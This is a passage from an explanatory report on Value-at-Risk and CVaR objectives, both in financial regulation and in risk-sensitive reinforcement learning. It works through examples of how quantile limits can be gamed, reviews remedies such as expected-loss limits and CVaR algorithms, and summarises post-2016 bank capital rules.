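| Reach the floor in state 1 | 69 | 4 | 26.7 |
| Reach the floor in state 2 | 20.25 | 69 | 30.5 |

The investor cannot afford the floor in both states, so the permitted plans form two separate groups. The plan halfway between the last two pays about 45 and 37, both below the floor. An investor who starts with the floor in state 1 and improves the plan in small steps will never reach the better plan.

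The best plan also breaks the rule of leaving the most expensive states uninsured. The investor insures state 2 even though it is more expensive relative to its probability, with a ξ of 0.75 against 0.5 for state 1. Reaching 69 in state 1 would cost 23 of the available 24 and leave almost nothing for state 2.

The number of local optima can grow exponentially with the number of states. Daníelsson and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any plan satisfies both the budget and the limit is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

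One proposal is to split states with lotteries. If a coin toss divides state 1 into two halves, the investor can buy the floor in just one of them. The payoffs are then 69 and 37.5 in the two halves and 25 in state 2, and the certainty equivalent rises to 40.1. Randomizing lets an investor whose goal is not itself a quantile satisfy the quantile limit more cheaply, although it cannot raise the value of a pure quantile objective.

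Splitting can also restore the rule about expensive states and make the problem easy to solve. The Italian government has issued similar bonds, with a yearly lottery to decide which ones it repays early. Daníelsson and colleagues predict that VaR rules will increase demand for such securities, but they support this with worked examples instead of market data.

### Lowering VaR while enlarging the tail

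A trader can also meet a limit by changing the portfolio so that VaR falls while extreme losses grow. Daníelsson warns in his 2001 paper that specially designed trades make this easy, because VaR depends on a single quantile. The trader needs only two kinds of put option, which pay their holder when the market falls.

Suppose a trading desk's loss is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 million, so its 99% VaR is 23.3 million. The desk buys an option that covers any loss beyond 15 million. It pays for this by selling 10.8 options, each of which obliges it to pay the amount by which the original loss exceeds 24 million. If each option is priced at its expected payoff, the proceeds from the sales equal the price of the option it buys.

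| | Before the options (millions) | After the options (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a mild fall | 10 | 10 |
| Loss in a larger fall | 20 | 15 |
| Loss in a severe fall | 30 | 80 |
| Loss in an extreme fall | 40 | 187 |
| 99% VaR | 23.3 | 15 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of cases | 26.7 | 44.3 |

The trick works because the original loss exceeds 24 million with a probability of only 0.8%, which is within the 1% that VaR leaves out. The new VaR of 15 million is accurate, so a supervisor who counts how often losses exceed it will find nothing wrong.

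### Exploiting errors in the estimate

Traders can also look for positions whose risk the firm underestimates. Ju and Pearson (1998), in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, point out that firms estimate VaR from past data and that a trader often knows where the estimates are wrong. The trader can then choose a portfolio whose true VaR exceeds the estimate and take more risk than the limit is meant to allow.

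Suppose a trader can choose among 20 independent positions with the same true volatility, and the firm estimates each volatility from 100 days of data. Each estimate is typically off by about 7%, and the lowest of the 20 is on average about 13% too low. By choosing that position, the trader can hold about 15% more than the limit would allow if the firm knew the true volatility.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. Ju and Pearson show that VaR estimates are also biased downwards when traders simply use the estimated risks to build portfolios that suit their goals, because those portfolios tend to favour assets whose risk has been underestimated. They found a downward bias, sometimes a very large one, under all three assumptions they examined about traders' motives. They calculated the effects of assumed behaviour, so their results do not show how often real traders exploit such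 errors.

The choice of model gives firms further room to report a low number. Daníelsson tested standard models on daily market data from the 1990s. With one common model, losses exceeded the 99% VaR on 0.37% to 2.18% of days instead of the expected 1%, depending on the asset and the length of the estimation data. For the S&P 500 alone, the rate ranged from 0.91% to 1.46%. Danielsson and Zhou (2017) conclude that a bank can easily and deliberately underreport its VaR without breaking regulations.

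Ju and Pearson suggest correcting the estimates for the bias they found. This could help with errors in measuring risk, but it would not stop the options trade, because the VaR in that case is already correct.

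## Objectives that count the tail, and what they cost

A quantile maximizer gains by enlarging its worst losses when its objective doesn't depend on their size, some action increases them in exchange for gains elsewhere, the agent can find that action, and nothing else limits the losses. The environment determines which such actions exist, and the agent's abilities determine whether it finds them. A designer who can change only the objective therefore has to include the size of these losses in it or add a limit on them.

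### Averaging the worst outcomes

CVaR is the average return over the worst α share of outcomes, so losses in the tail affect it. The table gives scores for the four plans in the example with states G and B at α = 0.09.

| Action in G | Action in B | VaR | CVaR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 10 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| Gamble | Safe | 0 | −52.8 | 6.08 |
| Safe | Gamble | 10 | −438.9 | −30.3 |
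| Gamble | Gamble | 12 | −496.9 | −33.72 |

If the agent gambles in both states, its worst 9% of outcomes consist of a 0.04 chance of −1,000 and a 0.0475 chance of −100, with the remaining 0.0025 taken from the chance of 12. Their average is (−40 − 4.75 + 0.03) / 0.09 = −496.9. An agent that maximizes CVaR plays safe in both states, which lowers its VaR from 12 to 10.

In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) prefer CVaR to VaR because an agent that optimizes a single quantile may not avoid catastrophes. CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α.

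CVaR is also coherent, and a formula that Hau and colleagues use shows why. In this formula, CVaR is the lowest mean an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if it cannot make any outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was. The adversary does this by putting all the probability on the worst α share. When an agent adds two returns, the adversary has to choose one set of probabilities for both, so it can do no more damage than if it attacked each return separately. CVaR therefore satisfies superadditivity, the axiom that VaR violates.

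For the two independent loans that each lose 100 with probability 0.04, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is −80 per loan. A lender who holds both has a CVaR of −103.2, while a lender who doubles one loan has −160. Splitting the money is therefore better under CVaR, although it was worse under VaR.

CVaR is risk-neutral within the tail. Suppose one plan loses 100 in the worst tenth of cases, and another loses 10 with probability 0.099 and 5,000 with probability 0.001. At α = 0.10 their CVaRs are −100 and −59.9, so an agent maximizing CVaR chooses the plan with the extreme loss. It would make the same choice for any extreme loss below 9,010.

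CVaR does not always bound the loss either. Suppose an agent whose return is otherwise certain can sell insurance against an event with probability 0.001, at a fixed premium per unit of cover.

| Objective | Lowest premium at which selling pays |
|---|---|
| VaR at α = 0.10 | Anything above 0 |
| Mean | Anything above 0.001 |
| CVaR at α = 0.10 | Anything above 0.01 |

When the price is above its threshold, each agent wants to sell as much cover as it can. The CVaR agent demands 1/α times the expected payout, so it refuses many trades that the other two accept. But if buyers are frightened enough to pay 0.02, it also takes on unlimited liabilities. Lowering α to 0.01 raises its threshold to 0.1, and at α = 0.001 it never sells for less than the full amount insured. Under VaR, lowering α doesn't give this protection, because the agent can always look for a rarer event to insure.

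### Limiting the expected loss

Basak and Shapiro proposed a different remedy for investors who maximize expected utility. In place of a limit on the probability of ending below a floor K, they limit the present value of the shortfall:

E[ ξ · max(K − W, 0) ] ≤ ε,

where W is final wealth and ξ is the state price. Both a likelier shortfall and a deeper one use up more of the allowance ε. The investor again ends above the floor in good states and exactly at it in intermediate ones. In the worst states, the investor now buys partial insurance. Basak and Shapiro prove that wealth in these states is at least as high as it would be without any limit.

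The table extends their main illustration, with logarithmic utility, initial wealth of 100, a floor of 90 and an allowance of 1. The figures follow from their formulas.

| | No limit | VaR limit, α = 0.01 | Expected-loss limit | Floor in every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in a good state (ξ = 0.7) | 142.9 | 127.6 | 126.7 | 124.3 |
| Wealth in an intermediate state (ξ = 1.5) | 66.7 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
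| Wealth in one of the worst states (ξ = 2.5) | 40.0 | 35.7 | 65.9 | 90 |
| Average wealth in the worst 1% of states | 39.5 | 35.3 | 65.1 | 90 |
| Probability of ending below 90 | 0.278 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0 |

The investor with the expected-loss limit misses the floor about three times as often as the one with the VaR limit, but loses much less in the worst states. In good states their wealth differs by less than 1%. Under the expected-loss limit, final wealth doesn't jump at the edge of the worst states as it does under the VaR limit, so the investor has no reason to bet heavily just before the deadline. This investor never holds a larger share of wealth in stocks than an investor with no limit.

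How much better an expected-loss limit performs than a VaR limit depends on how strict the expected-loss limit is. Basak and Shapiro find that losses are often two to ten times as large under the VaR limit, but some of their comparisons use very tight expected-loss limits. For their least risk-averse investor, with a one-year horizon and α = 0.05, the ratio falls from 16 to 8 to 4 as the allowed expected loss rises from 0.5% to 1% to 2% of initial wealth.

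The comparison is fairer when the allowance is close to what the VaR investor loses. With logarithmic utility and a three-month horizon, that investor's losses in the worst states have a present value of 0.5%, 1.1% and 1.7% of initial wealth at α = 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. Losses in those states under the VaR limit are 1.96, 1.57 and 1.31 times as large as under allowances of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, so the allowance still reduces losses, but by less than the headline range.

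Like CVaR, this limit controls an average. Ignoring the weighting by state prices, an expected loss of 1 can be a 1% chance of losing 100 or a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million.

### Floors on the loss

The tail argument depends on losses having no bound, and a hard floor supplies one. A hard floor corresponds to setting α or ε to zero. As the last column of the table shows, it reduces wealth in the good state to 124.3, compared with 142.9 for an investor with no limit. The investor must also be able to afford the floor. With an interest rate of 5%, an investor with 100 cannot guarantee more than 105.1 after a year.

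In the G and B example, a floor of −50 rules out both gambles. A floor of −500 rules out only the gamble in B, and a quantile maximizer at α = 0.10 would still gamble in G. As in the market with capped debt, the agent may accept outcomes as low as the floor if that raises its quantile.

A more basic difficulty is that a floor rules out any chance of a worse outcome, however small. If returns are normally distributed, every risky holding violates every floor. If even the safest action has some chance of an outcome below the floor, no policy satisfies it. The designer then has to tolerate a small probability of falling below it, which turns the floor back into a quantile constraint.

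### Constraints at several levels

One compromise is to impose several such constraints. For example, an agent could maximize VaR at 0.10 while keeping the probability of losing more than 50 at or below 0.01, and the probability of losing more than 500 at or below 0.001. This leaves fewer losses unpenalized. The first limit alone excludes both gambles in the G and B example, since the one in G loses 100 with probability 0.0475 and the one in B loses 1,000 with probability 0.04.

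The incentive remains for events with probabilities below the smallest level. The insured event in the earlier example has a probability of exactly 0.001, so an agent with these two limits could sell unlimited cover against it at any positive premium. Adding a limit at 0.0001 would stop that, but the agent could then look for a rarer event.

Planning also becomes harder because the agent has to satisfy all the limits together. It can still check every limit from the same accumulated reward, but a single backward pass for one target is not enough. The agent may also do better by choosing at random between policies, which never helps with a single quantile objective.

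### Breaking ties in favour of a better tail

The remedy that gives up the least is the tie-break described earlier, with CVaR instead of the mean as the second criterion. In the G and B example at α = 0.10, the agent then plays safe in B, which raises its CVaR from −446 to −47.2 and leaves its VaR at 12.

At α = 0.09, there is no tie to break, and the agent accepts a CVaR of −496.9. The rule stops the agent from being indifferent between tails, but the agent still has an incentive to worsen them, because any gain in the quantile, however small, outweighs any loss beyond it.

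A designer can strengthen the rule by treating near-ties as ties. If the agent chooses the policy with the highest CVaR among those whose VaR is within 2 of the best, it plays safe in both states at α = 0.09. This works when worsening the tail would improve VaR only slightly.

Allowing a tolerance on the VaR hardly helps in the market with ten equally likely states. If the agent's debt cannot exceed 1,000, its best VaR at α = 0.10 is 358.0. A tolerance of 10 lets the VaR fall to 348.0, which reduces the debt only to about 957. Without a debt limit, there is no best VaR from which to measure the tolerance.

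### A CVaR recursion that reports the wrong value

In 2015 Yinlam Chow and co-authors proposed a popular method for computing the best policy under CVaR. It adds the current risk level to the state and works backwards, in a way that resembles the budget recursion for VaR. In 2023 Hau and colleagues showed that this method can miss the optimum however finely the agent divides the risk levels.

Their counterexample has one decision. The agent reaches state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 1, it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. In state 2, it receives 10. The level is α = 0.5.

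If the agent gambles, the worst half of its outcomes consists of a 0.2 chance of −50 and 0.3 of the probability mass on 10, so the CVaR is (−10 + 3) / 0.5 = −14. If it takes the sure payment, the worst half is all zeros and the CVaR is 0, which is the best attainable.

The recursion divides the worst half between the two states. Let ζ be the share that comes from state 1. For a fixed action, the CVaR is the lowest value over all possible shares of

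ζ · CVaR_ζ(state 1) + (1 − ζ) · 10.

| Share from state 1 | Value with the gamble | Value with the sure payment | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all shares | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The lowest value in each of the two middle columns is the correct CVaR for that action. The recursion takes the higher value at each share and then finds the lowest of those, which is 4. In effect, it lets the agent take the sure payment when the share is 0.4 and gamble when the share is 1. No policy can do this, because the agent doesn't observe the share in state 1; the share is only used to calculate the average. At a share of 0.6 the two actions tie, so an agent that relies on the recursion could choose the gamble, expecting 4 and getting −14.

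For a fixed policy, the recursion gives the right answer. The error comes from swapping the minimum over shares with the agent's choice of action. The VaR recursion avoids this error because it uses a maximum instead of a minimum. Hau and colleagues point out that several later papers relied on the faulty result, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles.

### Tracking the accumulated reward

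Another method avoids the problem. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott described it in 2011. It starts from the formula

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z − E[max(z − X, 0)] / α }.

For a fixed target z, the agent only has to minimize its average shortfall. This is an ordinary mean, so the agent can plan backwards if it keeps track of the reward it has accumulated or, equivalently, of the target that remains. Without discounting, the recursion is

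H_t(s, z) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · H_{t+1}(s′, z − r(s, a, s′)),

with H_T(s, z) = max(z, 0) at the end. The recursion for VaR differs only in this last line, where it charges 1 for any shortfall instead of the size of the shortfall.

With a target of 10 in the counterexample, the average shortfall in state 1 is 10 for the sure payment and 0.4 × 60 = 24 for the gamble, so the agent takes the sure payment. State 2 has no shortfall, so the formula gives 10 − (0.5 × 10) / 0.5 = 0. No other target gives a higher value, so the method finds the true optimum.

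This accuracy makes the problem larger. The accumulated reward can take a continuous range of values, and Hau and colleagues note that researchers have considered the method inefficient for this reason. The search over targets is also harder than for VaR. The CVaR formula can have several peaks once the agent chooses a new policy for each target, so a binary search is not enough and the agent may have to try many targets.

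Nor does CVaR cure the reversals of plan described earlier.

### Learning from the worst episodes

CVaR has a further drawback when the agent does not know the transition probabilities, because the standard policy gradient method uses only the worst α share of each batch of episodes. With 20 episodes and α = 0.10, at most two affect the update. The method weights each episode it uses by how far its return fell below the quantile, so a loss of a million has far more influence than a shortfall of 0.1.

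Luo and Delage describe two consequences. The agent learns nothing from its successes, which Ido Greenberg and co-authors called "blindness to success" in 2022. Learning also stops completely if all the worst episodes have the same return, because that return then equals the quantile and every weight is zero.

Their remedy uses quantiles to speed up an objective that counts the tail. It maximizes

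(1 − ω) · CVaR_α + ω · (average of VaR_β for β from 0 to α),

where ω is between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal, so the objective is still CVaR. What changes is how the agent estimates the gradient. For the quantile term, it learns a value for each state and level from every step of every episode, using a recursion based on the one behind VaR-Q-learning. Each episode starts with a level drawn at random between 0 and α, and the agent updates the level as rewards arrive.

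Luo and Delage tested the method on three tasks, with 20 episodes per update and 10 runs of each:

- In a maze, the shortest route crosses a cell whose reward has a standard deviation of 30. The standard CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the new one quickly settled on the longer, safer route.
- In a lunar landing task, landing on the right adds a random reward with a standard deviation of 100. Only the new method learned to land on the left almost every time.
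- In a task of balancing a pendulum, the reward becomes noisy on one side. The standard method learned to avoid that side, but slowly, while the new method combined high returns with caution.

In all three tasks, the danger is symmetric noise that the agent encounters whenever it enters a certain region. The results are good evidence of faster learning, but no task includes disasters so rare that most batches would contain none. Luo and Delage also restrict the agent to policies that use only the current state. It is still an open question whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start, but if ω shrinks to zero during training, the method has the same convergence properties as the standard one.

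*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent for systems that run indefinitely. The agent minimizes the CVaR of the cost in a single period after the system reaches a steady state. It learns from one continuous run by updating a quantile, the action values and the policy at different speeds.

In a small example with two states and two actions, the algorithm ran 30 times for a million steps each. The policy that looked best under the initial estimates had a CVaR of 2.21, measured on costs, so lower is better. In all 30 runs, the algorithm ended up favouring the best policy, which has a CVaR of 0.73, although continued exploration raised the agent's actual CVaR to 0.81. In larger experiments, the algorithm came closer to the optimum on average than Rojas and Lee's method.

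The guarantees are narrower than these results suggest. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if it comes close enough to one late in learning. One of their conditions requires the system to spend more than half its time in a particular state under every policy, and their machine-replacement example does not meet this condition. The objective gives the same value to ten bad periods in a row as to ten scattered ones, so it cannot replace the CVaR of a total return when losses accumulate.

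### Estimating and checking a tail average

Even measuring the CVaR of a fixed policy takes more data than measuring its VaR. Suppose a policy loses 1,000,000 with probability 0.0005, and an analyst estimates its CVaR at α = 0.01 from 1,000 episodes. The loss contributes −50,000 to the true CVaR, but with probability 0.61 it never occurs in the sample and contributes nothing to the estimate. If it occurs once, it contributes −100,000. The VaR estimate hardly changes either way, but only because VaR does not depend on the size of the loss.

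CVaR forecasts are also harder to check than VaR forecasts. VaR forecasts can be scored with a penalty, but no such penalty exists for CVaR alone, only for VaR and CVaR together. Counting the losses that exceed VaR cannot confirm a CVaR forecast either, because CVaR depends on how large those losses are.

### Bank capital rules since 2016

Banking regulators accepted these drawbacks. In January 2016, the Basel Committee (2016) replaced VaR with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, in its market risk standard. It said the change would "help to ensure prudent capture of 'tail risk'" and so maintain banks' capital in periods of market stress. According to the BIS's *Revised market risk framework* (2017), weaknesses in the earlier rules had left banks with far too little capital against their trading positions before the 2008 financial crisis.

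AnalystPrep's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)* explains that the level changed from 99% for VaR to 97.5% for expected shortfall. For normally distributed losses the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the reform matters mainly when the tail is heavier. The options trade described earlier cuts a desk's 99% VaR from 23.3 to 15 million but raises its 97.5% expected shortfall from 23.4 to 26.7 million. That increase is only 14%, even though the trade turns an extreme loss of 40 million into one of 187 million.

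The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, which replaced the 2016 standard, kept expected shortfall for banks that use their own models. Under the new framework, supervisors still backtest those models by counting how often losses exceed a one-day VaR. VaR also remains in use in countries that have not yet put the framework into force, though the Committee had expected them to do so by January 2019.

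The EU postponed its market risk rules by two years, the longest delay its law allowed. On 4 June 2026, the European Commission set out a plan in *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* to apply them from 1 January 2027. For three years, a multiplier would offset the capital increase for adversely affected banks. The Commission wanted to protect EU banks from competitors in countries that were moving more slowly. The plan was subject to review by the European Parliament and the Council. On 3 December, Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission was still working on longer-term changes.

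Most of the UK's new bank capital rules take effect on 1 January 2027, but HM Treasury gives 1 January 2028 as the date for the rules on banks' own market risk models. Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) reports that banks keep their existing permissions until then, so they can still use models based on VaR. The regulator delayed this part because it did not know when other countries would act.

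US regulators' latest proposal, issued on 19 March 2026, would replace the current VaR-based measure with one based on expected shortfall (Orrick, 2026). The regulators argued that the new measure "better accounts for extreme losses" (quoted in National Mortgage News, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*). The proposal set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

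A bank that adopts the framework can use a standardised formula instead of modelling its own expected shortfall. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, both chose the formula. Wilkes (2026) found in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expected further reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly.
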